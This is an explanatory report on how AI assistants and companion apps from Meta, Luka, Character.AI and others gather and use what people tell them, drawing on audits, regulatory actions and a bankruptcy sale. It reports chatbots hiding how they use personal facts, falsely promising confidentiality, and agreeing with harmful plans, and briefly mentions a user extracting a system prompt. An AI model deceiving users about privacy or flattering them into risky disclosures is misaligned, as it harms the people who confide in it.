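Meta AI is Meta's general assistant, available in its social apps and in a standalone app. Meta advertised it as "built to get to know you", according to an article from the University of Sydney (2025). Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler found that the app kept a copy of everything by default and that deleting its memory took some effort. Meta replied that the app gives people "transparency and control".

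A purported copy of Meta AI's instructions in WhatsApp suggests that the assistant gets to know users just by remembering what they say, rather than by asking questions. A Reddit user got the model to produce the text, and the investor Tunguz reprinted it in a blog post. Meta hasn't confirmed it, and models can make mistakes when they reproduce their prompts.

In this copy, the model receives "saved facts" about the user, along with their interests, location, age and gender. It is supposed to use the saved facts to make its replies "feel personal and special". The text contains no instruction to ask for more facts and no mention of advertising. It does include an instruction not to infer anything beyond what the model has been given or what the user has told it. However, this seems to be only the part of the prompt that deals with user data, so there could be instructions about questions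 elsewhere.

The model is also told not to reveal that it is using this information. For example, it should write "if you are interested in" rather than "given your interest in". If a user directly asks what it knows about them, it can share some of the information, including up to five saved facts and three interests. A user who doesn't ask might mention in March that they have stopped drinking, then get a suggestion for an alcohol-free bar in May without realizing why. People can't easily judge whether to answer a question if the chatbot hides how it uses the answers.

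The prompt also has instructions for when the saved facts include that someone doesn't drink but their interests include alcohol. The two lists evidently come from different sources. The interests might come from people's activity elsewhere on Meta's apps, in which case the company can learn a good deal about someone before its chatbot asks them anything.

### From chats to advertisements

In October 2025, Meta (2025) announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose which posts and ads to show them. The change took effect on December 16 and covered text and voice chats. Meta gave the example of someone who talks to Meta AI about hiking and then sees hiking groups, friends' posts about trails, or ads for boots.

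Meta said it doesn't use conversations about certain subjects to show people ads:

- religious, political and philosophical beliefs
- sexual orientation
- health
- racial or ethnic origin
- trade union membership

These exclusions cover some of the most sensitive things people tell chatbots but omit many others, such as a breakup, loneliness or trouble paying the rent. The promise also applies only to ads, and Meta didn't say whether it would use a conversation about religion to choose which posts someone sees.

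The announcement said the change would apply in "most regions". The Deep View reported that the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea were the exceptions because of their privacy laws. Meta said it hoped to offer the more personalized service everywhere soon.

People elsewhere could opt out only by not using Meta AI, according to Roytburg (2025), in *Meta just tied your private AI chats to its ad business*. They could still adjust their ad preferences. They could also use Meta AI on WhatsApp without affecting what they saw on Facebook or Instagram if they hadn't linked their WhatsApp account to their other Meta accounts.

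Meta told Roytburg that ads would not appear inside chatbot conversations. This may make it harder for people to connect an ad with something they told a chatbot. But Christy Harris, a privacy manager at Meta, said people already assumed the company was using their chats for advertising.

The updated privacy policy covers prompts, which can include "questions, messages, media and other information", according to Gizmodo. That wording doesn't distinguish facts people volunteer from answers to a chatbot's questions. If someone told a film character chatbot which soundtracks they liked, Meta could presumably treat the answer much like a volunteered remark about hiking.

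Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, which tracked changes to the policy, found that Facebook had also removed details of the information it uses to choose which ads and commercial content to show.

### Muse and its dossiers

In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, an AI agent that can send emails, book travel and buy things for its user. Unlike Meta AI, it doesn't share people's conversations or the data on its virtual machine with the company's ad systems, according to Meta (2026). Meta trains its models on people's interactions with Muse by default, but users can turn this off.

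Fried (2026) points out in *Meta's new motto* that some of Muse's protections don't apply to people who use Meta AI through Facebook, Instagram or the Meta AI app. Someone could therefore discuss the same holiday with two of Meta's assistants under different rules.

Muse still learns a great deal about people. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) analyzed the agent's internal instructions, which users can read in its files. Every hour, Muse updates its notes on the user and the people they mention in chats or in messages and emails it has read. The notes cover how people met, what they have argued about, and the "tensions and alliances" in the user's social group. Muse also tries to infer goals the user has "not said out loud".

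Meta didn't dispute these findings. It said Muse remembers what matters to people, including information they choose to share about others, so that it can be a helpful assistant.

That is partly convincing. An assistant that plans a dinner party needs to know who is vegetarian, and it might help to know which guests aren't speaking to each other. But it doesn't need a record of old quarrels to order groceries. Data minimization is hard to apply to an agent meant to help with someone's whole life, because almost any fact might eventually be useful.

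Muse also shows why counting intrusive questions can be a poor way to measure how much a company learns. If Muse can read a friend's email about a couple's argument, it doesn't have to ask about the relationship. Users choose which services Muse can access and can limit its permission to a particular task or period, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). But the friend who wrote the email still ends up in Muse's notes, even if they don't use Muse.

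Some of Muse's instructions could encourage people to confide in it. It is supposed to "strengthen your relationship" with the user by noticing inside jokes and shared history, and one line reads "You are becoming someone." In voice mode, it must never call itself AI. These instructions resemble the rapport-building in Zhan and colleagues' reciprocal prompt, but TIME doesn't quote any instruction to ask personal questions.

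Muse also records which of its prompts people respond to. An example in its instructions reads, "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM". Agents remove names and other identifying details from such lessons before sharing them with Meta to improve the product. TIME doesn't report how Meta measures whether a nudge succeeds. If any reply counts as success, Muse could learn to ask personal questions that get replies, even if advertisers never see the answers.

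Even without advertising, Meta has a commercial reason to collect personal facts. Muse has paid subscriptions, but Meta expects most people to use the free version and hopes to profit by taking a small fee from transactions. An agent with information about what someone wants can suggest more things for them to buy.

Users can tell Muse to forget something, but this doesn't necessarily erase the message where they shared it. Muse has instructions not to mention that the original message may remain visible in the chat. A user who regrets answering a question could therefore think they have removed more than they have.

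### Whether the questions are for advertisers

The reported Omni guidelines, the copied WhatsApp prompt, Meta's announcements and the Muse instructions that TIME describes do not show Meta telling or training a chatbot to ask for facts because advertisers want them. The Omni guidelines give retention as a reason for the follow-up messages. Meta's announcement about ads describes what the company does with conversations but doesn't explain why its chatbots ask questions.

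When Meta announced the change, the linguist Emily Bender told Roytburg that the obvious next concern was whether the chatbot would start "nudging people to disclose information that makes them more targetable". She was raising a possibility and had not found that this was happening.

The order of events doesn't show whether Project Omni was connected to advertising. Business Insider reported on the project more than five months before Meta began using AI chats for ads, so the two may be unrelated. But Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had already said in May 2025 that Meta AI would eventually make money through ads or subscriptions.

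Meta may also have no need to make its chatbots ask for particular facts. If it can use most of what people say to choose ads, any conversation about hobbies or holidays could be useful, and longer conversations will usually contain more of this information. Bender similarly said that the change probably gave Meta more reason to keep people chatting. Even if a question about soundtracks is meant only to bring someone back to the app, Meta could benefit from learning what music they like.

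This makes the engagement and data explanations hard to separate, but the rules for ads suggest a test. Researchers could send Meta AI identical messages from new accounts in the United States and the United Kingdom, and count its personal questions on different subjects. If it asked American users more about travel and shopping, but not more about health or religion, that would be some evidence that advertising affected its questions. The evidence would be stronger if the difference appeared only after December 16, 2025, but checking this would require older conversations.

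Advertising could still be a reason even if there were no difference, because Meta might use the same model and instructions in both countries. A difference could have another cause, such as local safety rules.

Meta plans to offer a version of Muse that encrypts conversations and other data with a key that only the user holds, so that the company can't read them. That version may allow a cleaner test of whether Muse asks personal questions because Meta wants to collect the answers. If it asks just as many as the current version, that explanation would be less likely, unless Meta had left the agent's behavior unchanged.

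## Replika and other companion apps: audits, complaints and a fine

An assistant like Muse learns about people while doing tasks for them, but a companion app does few tasks and mainly sells personal conversation. The American company Luka launched Replika, one of the oldest of these apps, in 2017. It gives each user a single chatbot that acts as a friend, romantic partner or mentor.

In 2024, Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, reviewed 11 romantic chatbots. It usually criticizes products for collecting more personal data than their services need, but that standard was hard to apply here because these services consist largely of getting people to share intimate things.

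### How Replika gets people to confide

New Replika users fill in a long survey about their desires and mental health before their first conversation, according to *Playing Games with My Heart*, an audit of five companion apps by Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026). Some of the answers could help the user. A chatbot told that someone is depressed, for example, could take more care over what it encourages them to do. But the survey also gives Luka, Replika's developer, sensitive facts about its customers. Rauh and colleagues recorded what the app displayed, and couldn't see what Luka did with the answers.

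The app can also encourage disclosure without asking for it. Replika shows users a diary of what its character "did" and "thought" while they were away. Rauh and colleagues felt that some entries primed people to discuss certain subjects and disclose more. Users may reciprocate because reading an entry is a little like hearing a friend confide something. The diary also suggests that the character has been living its own life, so users may feel they should report on theirs.

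Replika remembers facts about its users, which gives them another reason to share. Someone who mentions a sick mother today may get a kinder conversation next week. Remembering these facts also lets the chatbot ask more personal questions later, as Meta's follow-up rules would have allowed.

Replika also rewards people for using it. They get in-app currency the first time they open the app each day, and a level tracks their relationship with the character. Grok's romance meter rewarded disclosure, but Rauh and colleagues don't say that Replika's levels do, so the rewards are better evidence that Luka wants people to come back than that it wants their secrets.

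### What users had told it

Henriksen, Asadi and colleagues, in *I tell him everything that I do*, analyzed 111 posts and 4,401 comments from Reddit's largest forum for Replika users. They collected the posts in May 2024 and sorted what people wrote into themes.

Users told Replika about their days, their mental health and their sexual preferences. One shared every detail of daily life with the chatbot, which recorded them in its diary. Others called their Replika a safe space or a sounding board. Some wanted to share more, for instance by connecting the app to their calendar and health app.

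Few of the discussions were explicitly about privacy. Some users wondered whether advertisers would get their conversations, and one had become hesitant to discuss intimate topics in case new rules led to judgment later. Another suspected that Luka had all the data it needed from a person after six or seven months and then no longer cared about them. This is the strongest form of the data explanation, but it is only one user's suspicion.

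One user commented that Replikas "might ask for personal information and secrets", and that this could lead to a kind of dependency. Henriksen and colleagues reworded quotations to protect people's privacy, so these may not be the user's exact words.

A single comment can't show how often Replika asks for secrets. The researchers read users' accounts of their conversations, not the conversations themselves, so they usually couldn't tell whether the user or the chatbot had raised a subject. The forum probably attracts people who are unusually attached to their chatbots. About half of the posts the researchers collected were the most popular ones from 2023, the year Luka angered many users by restricting erotic role-play.

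### How often Replika sounded curious

*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) came closer to counting Replika's questions. The researchers had a version of Google's Gemini play nine fictional users, most of whom had a condition such as depression, post-traumatic stress disorder or an eating disorder. Each talked to a paid Replika account in boyfriend or girlfriend mode. The conversations began with 40 exchanges about the users' lives, then moved on to risky scenarios such as planning to skip meals or sharing financial information.

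Juneja and Lomidze used a model that recognizes 28 emotion categories to label each of Replika's 1,674 replies with its strongest emotion. Curiosity was the most common, at 39.8%, followed by caring, at 20.7%. They suggest that curiosity gets users to elaborate and keeps them engaged, but they didn't test whether curious replies made conversations longer.

The 39.8% isn't a count of questions, let alone intrusive ones, because a caring reply can end with a question and a curious one might be about somebody's job. In one conversation, a user with post-traumatic stress disorder mentioned a daughter who loved building things, and Replika asked whether the daughter was interested in working on cars, as the user was. The question was about family, but the user had brought up the daughter, and most friends would ask something similar.

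The test also gave Replika a lot to ask about, because the researchers told the simulated users to share their own experiences in the opening exchanges instead of asking about the chatbot's. Replika might have asked far fewer personal questions of a real user who spent the evening discussing films.

Juneja and Lomidze repeated the test with two Character.AI characters, a boyfriend and a girlfriend. The most common labels were neutral, at 46.9%, and caring, at 15.1%. The users had the same problems and scenarios, so emotional disclosures don't seem to make every companion as curious as Replika. This is some evidence that imitation isn't the whole explanation, because both models presumably learned from plenty of human conversation. Luka may have trained or instructed its chatbot to show more interest in people. But the Character.AI characters' own personas could also explain the difference.

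In one scenario, a chatbot did encourage a disclosure it had no good use for. A simulated user who wanted help with budgeting, which doesn't require card numbers, offered the details of her checking account and credit cards. Replika thanked her for her trust, told her to go ahead, and promised to set everything up "securely and efficiently".

But this user offered the details before Replika asked for them. Juneja and Lomidze had GPT-5 classify the replies, and it labelled 90.9% of them as supportive or as mirroring what the user had said. Replika also went along with users' plans to stop eating or keep drinking, which would not obviously help anyone collect financial data. The simplest explanation for its reply about the bank details is that it tends to agree with whatever people propose.

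GPT-5 labelled 7.6% of the replies in the financial scenarios as harmful. In a check of 250 exchanges from the whole test, its safety labels matched the researchers' labels 86.8% of the time. That agreement is high enough to show that harmful replies occur, but labelling errors could make a rate as low as 7.6% quite inaccurate.

### The complaint to the FTC

In January 2025, the advocacy groups Young People's Alliance, Encode and Tech Justice Law Project asked the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate Replika. The FTC enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, and anyone can send it a complaint.

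The groups accused Luka of deceptive marketing and manipulative design. Henriksen and colleagues summarize the complaint as alleging that Replika exploits people's emotional dependence, makes them more anxious offline, and displaces their human relationships through aggressive efforts to make money. The FTC doesn't have to act on a complaint or decide whether its allegations are true.

The complaint is mainly about how Luka advertises Replika and gets people attached to it. Personal questions could be part of this if they deepen that attachment, but the groups that filed it could be right about the advertising and the dependence even if Replika never asked an intrusive question.

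### The Italian fine

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. Replika had no way of checking users' ages. In 2025, the authority fined Luka €5 million for breaking the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law.

Under the GDPR, a company needs a *legal basis* for using personal data, such as the person's consent or a contract that requires it. The authority found that, as of February 2023, Luka hadn't properly identified one for its use of Replika users' data. It also found that the privacy policy was inadequate, and that Luka had no age checks at the time even though it said minors couldn't use the app. Luka had since added checks, but the authority considered them deficient. It ordered the company to comply with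 the law and opened a separate investigation into how Luka used personal data to develop and train its model.

Unlike the advocacy groups' allegations, these are a regulator's findings. They cover legal basis, transparency and age checks, but not what the chatbot asks. Luka could fix all three problems without changing any of Replika's questions. The company would have needed a legal basis for storing what people volunteered even if Replika had never asked a question.

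The investigation into training could prove more relevant. If Luka trains its models on users' conversations, it has a reason to want more of them, and more revealing ones. But that wouldn't show whether Luka made the chatbot ask questions for this purpose.

Luka has said on Reddit that safety is one of its priorities, but it was explaining why it doesn't allow nudity, not responding to the complaint or the fine. Some users replied that the company was mostly protecting its own business.

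Rauh and colleagues found similar privacy problems in other companion apps. Under Linky's and Nomi's policies, the companies could use data for "any purpose", which the researchers consider incompatible with the GDPR. HiWaifu's terms were unclear about whether the app shared users' messages with third parties. The AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group that led the audit, reports in a policy brief that every companion app it examined mentions using data to train AI.

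### Audits of policies and code

Most audits of companion apps examine what companies do with people's answers rather than how chatbots get them. In Mozilla's 2024 review, researchers read privacy policies, checked security practices and counted trackers, which are bits of code that pass information about users to other companies. Mozilla gave all 11 apps its warning label and found that 10 might share or sell personal data, or didn't provide enough information to rule this out.

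Mozilla reported an average of 2,663 trackers a minute, but one app, Romantic AI, had 24,354. If the average covers all 11 apps, the other ten averaged about 490. That is still a lot of tracking, but Romantic AI makes the overall average a poor guide to romantic chatbots in general.

Mozilla also wrote that romantic chatbots are "built to ask you endless questions", and one of its researchers accused them of prying as much data as possible out of people. Mozilla published no count of questions to support either claim. CrushOn.AI stated in its policy that it might collect information about users' sexual health and prescribed medication. This shows that the company expected to receive such information, but a cautious lawyer might list it only because users are likely to mention it unprompted.

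The review is more than two years old, and the apps may have changed a lot since. A more recent audit found that some companion apps are still bad at protecting what people tell them. Williams (2026) reports in *AI girlfriend apps exposed private chats in security audit* that the security company Oversecured tested 17 apps on Google Play and found 14 critical flaws and 311 high-severity ones. An attacker could find a way to reach stored conversations in ten of the apps.

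Oversecured sells security scans, so it benefits from publicity about such flaws. It also withheld the apps' names because the companies hadn't fixed the problems, so its findings are hard for others to check.

Oversecured's *That AI You Confide in May Be an Open Book* (2026) describes a companion app whose chat window would run code from any malicious app on the same phone. An attacker could read the conversation, insert fake messages, or display a screen asking for personal data. A user might then answer the attacker's questions, thinking they came from their companion. Oversecured doesn't report that anyone has done this. It tested software rather than conversations, so its results don't show how often companion chatbots pry.

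### Audits of what people see in the apps

Rauh and colleagues examined the apps from a user's point of view. They chose Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi because they had many users, and followed a script on each in November 2025. The script covered signing up, exploring the free features, and then paying for a subscription and canceling it. Two researchers separately annotated recordings of most of this process, then compared their notes.

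The researchers recorded 276 dark patterns across the five apps. Replika had the most, with 63, and Nomi had the fewest, with 50. Many, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X" for declining, involved money, so the total doesn't measure prying. It also doesn't show why a company chose a design, because the researchers, like Shi and colleagues, did not consider intent.

They sent the characters only a few messages and didn't count the questions in the replies. But they noticed that characters in all five apps expressed openness, vulnerability or longing from the start, and tended to claim a connection with the user very soon after meeting them. Social penetration theory predicts that people grow close much more slowly. Romantic fiction or a company's wish to keep new users could explain the difference.

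Brigham, Qin and Kohno (2026) covered more apps in *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem*. They searched Apple's and Google's app stores in October 2025 and identified 489 apps that advertised AI companions. Two months later, one of the researchers examined 30 of these apps in detail. They were the ten most reviewed apps, ten others from the top 10%, and ten from the remaining 90%.

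Of these 30 apps, 23 asked for something beyond a name and age when people first opened the app or created an account. Many of the questions had a plausible use:

| What the app asked about | Apps out of 30 | How the answer could help the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user's gender or pronouns | 16 | The character can address them correctly |
| The gender they want in a companion | 7 | The app can suggest suitable characters |
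| Their sexual or romantic interests | 7 | The app can suggest a story or role |

These could all count as clarifying questions. The answers are still sensitive, because the gender someone wants in a romantic companion may reveal their sexual orientation. BALA AI's list of interests included "secret affair" and "domination". Apple has a "sensitive info" category for companies to declare when they collect facts such as sexual orientation. Only one of the apps that asked about orientation or interests had declared it.

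Other requests are harder to justify. Linky gave people in-app currency for uploading photos and supplying their height, weight and occupation. Someone's weight is hardly necessary for a flirtatious chat, and a company that rewards people for sharing such details presumably has a use for them. This looks like good evidence for the data explanation, but the company may want the details for people's profiles, since Rauh and colleagues found that Linky also lets human users message each other and resembles a dating app.

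PolyBuzz was the only one of the 30 apps that asked for the user's location. The app itself made this request, rather than a character in conversation. According to its privacy policy, PolyBuzz would use the location to train its AI algorithm, a purpose that has little to do with helping the user.

Brigham and colleagues found privacy policies for 27 of the apps. In nine, the companies said explicitly that they would use people's content to train models, and 14 were vague about it. Eleven policies also included warnings about putting personal information in chats. Tolan calls its companions friends, yet under its terms users "must not submit Input that (i) contains personal data". Such a warning may protect the company legally, but it doesn't stop a chatbot from asking users about personal matters such as their marriages.

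The researchers sent the characters nine messages from real chats in WildChat, some chosen to elicit sexual content, human-like behavior or a response to depression. They were looking for examples and didn't count the characters' questions. A fixed script is also a poor way to study prying, because the next message stays the same whatever the chatbot asks.

In their one-page summary *Risks in the AI Companion App Ecosystem*, Kohno, Qin and Brigham write that human-like features and engagement mechanisms "might function" as manipulative patterns, but that this needs further study.

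Researchers would need full conversations, not just screens and policies, to count intrusive questions properly. Juneja and Lomidze have built much of the software for this and collected over 3,000 exchanges from two apps. Someone could start by labelling the questions in those exchanges.

### How people manage their privacy

Some people who confide in companions also try to protect their privacy. In early 2025, Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 adults who used companion apps, ten of whom mainly used Replika. Four gave their companions fake names, and one signed up with a separate email address. Others withheld their full names, photos or social security numbers.

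Chiu and Foote's participants were often more open about their feelings. Several had discussed their health, relationships or family problems. P14 had shared "medium range" secrets but not "those deep, deep secrets". Participants used fake names to make it safer to tell the truth about everything else, unlike the people who lied to the blunter chatbots in Zhan and colleagues' trial.

A fake name may not protect people as much as they think. P1 felt comfortable sharing any text, believing it couldn't really be traced back to them the way a photo of their face could. But the makers of nine of the 30 apps Brigham and colleagues studied reported using device IDs to track people across other companies' apps and websites. Someone could also identify a user from details of their life, such as an unusual job and the town where they live.

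Participants trusted the chatbot more than the company behind it. P1 said Replika couldn't gossip because it didn't know any of the user's friends. P3 worried mostly about the company, and suspected it would keep a copy of deleted chats. Most participants felt they could control what they told the chatbot, but were less confident that they could withdraw it afterwards.

Even careful people could share more than they intended. P9 started with basic facts and disclosed more as the chatbot came to seem more human. P4 found it easy to "overshare, especially by mistake". P7 was more careful with ChatGPT than with the companion, partly because ChatGPT felt like a box to put information into, while the companion seemed to have an identity.

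Several participants disclosed things because their companions then gave them better conversations and more support. Some worried more about the company losing their chats than about it having too much data. In Google Play reviews that Rauh and colleagues collected, users similarly complained that they had to keep reminding characters of things they had already told them.

This makes the innocent explanation more plausible for companion apps. If someone wants a companion who knows them well, questions about their life may be part of what they asked for, even if the answers have no immediate use. It also means that a chatbot that asks the same personal question twice may no longer have the first answer.

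The interviews are better evidence of why people disclose personal information than of why chatbots ask for it. Chiu and Foote asked people what they shared and how they decided, but didn't measure how often the companions had asked. They also interviewed only current users, so they would have missed anyone who had quit because a chatbot asked for too much personal information.

### What the FTC wants to know

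Regulators can demand internal documents that researchers never see. In September 2025, the FTC sent orders about companion chatbots to seven companies: Alphabet, Character.AI's parent company, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Luka wasn't among them. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

In its orders, the FTC asked the companies how they make money from engagement, develop and approve characters, and use or share personal information from conversations. These subjects closely match three of the four suspicions about chatbots' questions. The FTC also asked how the companies process users' messages, generate replies, and test for harm, especially to children.

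The answers could include evidence missing from most of these cases, such as a company's test of how many users came back when a character asked more personal questions. But the public may not learn such details. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and didn't publish its report until September 2024. Its reports also tend to describe an industry's practices in general, leaving out much of what individual companies provided in confidence.

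### Whether the law limits what a chatbot can ask

A California law, SB 243, requires developers of companion chatbots to have safety protocols, as American Action Forum's *AI Companions* explains. The law mostly concerns suicide, the protection of minors, and people mistaking a chatbot for a human. Companies must have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts. When they know a user is a minor, they must also give a reminder at least every three hours to take a break, and take steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for that user.

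SB 243 doesn't generally restrict questions about people's relationships, health or secrets. Legislators removed a requirement from an earlier version that companies take steps to stop chatbots from encouraging greater engagement. That requirement might have affected personal questions indirectly. New York's law on AI companions also focuses on suicidal thoughts and on reminding people that they aren't talking to a human.

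A law banning sensitive questions would need exceptions. If a user tells a companion chatbot that everyone would be better off without them, asking whether they are thinking about suicide is a clarifying question, because the answer should change what the chatbot does next.

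## Character.AI's bankruptcy and the sale of its users' chats

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, went bankrupt in October 2026 and set about selling its app along with its users' chats. Luka and Meta can profit from what people tell their chatbots, but neither has had to put the conversations up for sale. The lawsuits and court filings contain much more about what Character Technologies could do with people's secrets than about why its chatbots got people to share them.

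### Kentucky's lawsuit

In January 2026, Kentucky became the first state to sue over an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). In the *Complaint* (2026), Kentucky Attorney General Russell Coleman accused Character Technologies and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, of breaking the state's consumer protection and privacy laws. Most of the complaint is about chatbots exposing children to sexual content or encouraging them to harm themselves, but part of it is about data.

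Coleman alleges that Character.AI's technology can "induce users into divulging their most private thoughts and emotions". He says the company used children's names, ages, and emotional or health-related disclosures to improve its model and earn subscription revenue. He also accuses it of "retroactively repurposing user data to fine tune its underlying LLM" without users' consent. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a smaller and more specialized set of examples.

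These allegations have not been proven. But the company acknowledges in its own documentation that it trains its models on users' interactions, as Jones (2026) points out in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, so the dispute is mostly about whether users knew and agreed.

### The bankruptcy and the opening bid

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on October 12, according to the news digest *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it deals with its debts, often by selling assets. Lawsuits from at least seven families, who blamed the company's chatbots for suicides or mental health problems, hastened its financial decline, Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*.

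The company split the sale in two. Disney offered $20 million for a license to some of its intellectual property, along with some of its legal claims. Others could bid for the rest, including the app, the AI models and the users' accounts.

On October 27, the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, asked for a *consumer privacy ombudsman*, an independent expert who advises the court on what personal data a company can sell and on what terms. Attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia also wanted an ombudsman, and had set nine conditions for anyone who acquired the platform and its data. The template contract that the company filed for bidders on November 5 included none of these conditions, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026).

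Judge Brendan Shannon at first encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but didn't require one. The court later ordered the appointment, according to a North Carolina attorney general's press release summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), and the US Trustee named Lucy Thomson on November 18. She must report on the privacy problems before the company can sell anything.

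On November 14, the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day, as the opening bidder for the app and its data. The bidder offered $10 million in cash and would take on some of the company's liabilities. Its name looks like a joke about the smirks and pangs in the characters' replies, which users had complained about.

Character Technologies tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge approved the opening bid on condition that the company name the backer. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that it was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

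By late November, 42 attorneys general were opposing the sale, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), which summarizes a press release from California's attorney general. They said the sale would include chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, along with IP addresses and the risk scores the company had given to users it flagged.

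Character.AI has only about 12 million monthly users worldwide, so many of those accounts must be inactive. The sale could still include the chats of someone who confided in a character in 2023 and then stopped using the site.

The attorneys general asked the judge to exclude certain kinds of sensitive data and the models trained on them. Jones explains that deleting a chat doesn't necessarily remove what a model learned from it. There is some precedent for making companies destroy models as well as data. In 2022, the FTC required the weight-loss company WW International and its subsidiary Kurbo to destroy any models they had built with personal information that Kurbo collected from children under 13.

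### The result of the auction

The company announced the result on December 2, a day after the planned auction date. Smirks and Pangs won with a bid worth over $32 million, more than three times its opening offer. The bid includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won its license for $20 million. If the sale to Smirks and Pangs falls through, Immersive Holdings can buy the platform instead.

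Judge Shannon still has to approve the sale. A hearing is planned for December 7 and 8, and the company hopes to complete the sale around the end of the month.

In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company says the deal is "not a sale of user data to a data buyer" and that the chats are moving with the platform so that people can keep using their accounts and characters. It also says the buyer will not receive the accounts of users under 18 or any data associated with them. Two days earlier, Hong (2026) had reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the auction would include minors' chats.

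The company can leave out minors' accounts only if it can identify them. According to the Kentucky Attorney General, until late 2025 it relied on whatever birthdate a user entered. A 15-year-old who claimed to be 20 could still have their chats transferred, unless the company's newer age checks have identified them as a minor.

### What the chatbots promised

Many users had reason to think their chats would stay private, because the chatbots told them so. According to the US Trustee's filing, a Character.AI chatbot assured users who asked about privacy that it would share nothing without their "explicit permission" and described itself as "a safe, confidential space to share openly".

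Testers from two consumer groups, the US PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, got similar assurances. A character posing as a therapist told them, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." According to *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026), a January 2026 report covered a researcher's tests of the five most popular therapist and psychiatrist characters, all of which claimed that the conversation was confidential.

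| What chatbots told people | What the company did or could do |
|---|---|
| They would share nothing without the user's "explicit permission" | Transfer personal information to a buyer if it sold the business, under its privacy policy |
| Whatever the user shared would stay "just between you and me" | Store the chats and train its models on users' interactions |

The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed on November 16 makes the conflict even clearer. It requires a court order allowing the company to transfer chats and account data "without requiring any further consent of any third parties" (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*).

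The chatbots probably weren't repeating information from the company. A model has no information about where its operator stores conversations or who can read them unless the operator includes it in the model's training or prompt. When someone asks a therapist character whether a chat is private, the model produces the kind of answer a therapist would give, which is a promise of confidentiality. Unlike a human therapist, a chatbot has no professional duties and no control over the notes, so it has no way of keeping that promise.

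These promises can elicit disclosures even if the chatbot never asks a question. Suppose a man tells a therapist character that he has done something his wife doesn't know about, then asks whether anyone else will see the chat. The character promises that it will stay between them, which removes his reason for keeping quiet, and he describes an affair. He might have stopped if the chatbot had told him that the company stores his messages and might one day transfer them to a new owner.

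In this example, the promise comes just as the man is deciding whether to go on. People who ask about privacy are often hesitating over something sensitive, so a false answer could affect the disclosures they would most regret. Such an answer might matter more than an intrusive question, which at least shows people that the chatbot is seeking information from them.

The Consumer Federation told the judge that the chatbots "encouraged users to share personal sensitive information" by assuring them of privacy. Its tests are good evidence of what the chatbots said, but they can't show how much more real users disclosed because of these assurances, since the testers weren't patients with secrets to protect. Cox and colleagues' friendly stranger and Zhan and colleagues' reciprocal chatbots made similar promises, but neither study isolated the effect of those promises.

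Character Technologies put disclaimers in its chats that, according to Kentucky's complaint, reminded users that characters weren't real people and that they shouldn't rely on them for professional advice. Neither warning covered privacy, so a user could know they were talking to software and still believe its promise to keep a secret.

The company could have tried to prevent these promises by giving every character a short, accurate description of what happens to chats. It also had some warning about its therapist characters, because 22 organizations signed a complaint about "therapist" chatbots in June 2025, seven months before the report on the five characters. This suggests that the company was careless about what its characters promised, but doesn't show that it wanted them to lie.

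### Whether the privacy policy allows the sale

Character Technologies argues that its privacy policy already permits the transfer. The US Trustee acknowledged that the policy allows the company to transfer personal information if the company is sold, but called the policy "ambiguous". The company had also updated the policy on July 1, while it was "actively seeking to sell its assets". The US Trustee therefore wanted a record of what earlier versions allowed and how the company had told users about changes.

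The earlier versions of the policy matter because most users presumably shared their secrets before July. If those versions already mentioned a sale, the company can reasonably argue that users accepted the possibility, even if few of them read it. If the company added this permission only when it was looking for a buyer, it would be relying on terms that didn't exist when people confided in its characters.

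The attorneys general reply that the company told users in its policy that "we do not sell" personal information. They argue that this was a promise never to sell it (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). They also argue that privacy laws still apply to a bankrupt company.

The two sides may partly disagree about what selling data means. In its December statement, the company distinguished handing chats to a data broker from transferring a working app to a new owner. The difference is real, because a user who wants to continue a two-year story with a character needs the new owner to have the chats. But many former users have no such need, and the company could have asked users whether they wanted to move to the new owner.

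Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Smalley that users should at least have to opt in. She said the buyer would have to follow the old privacy policy unless users agreed to new practices, which some might do in return for incentives.

The November contract provides little extra protection. Character Technologies makes assurances to the buyer about users' consent, age checks and minors, but these expire when the sale closes. The buyer doesn't commit to any privacy or safety rules after that. The contract also calls for the court to find that the buyer isn't liable for "any user interactions" before the sale, so a user misled by a therapist character before then might be unable to sue anyone who has much money.

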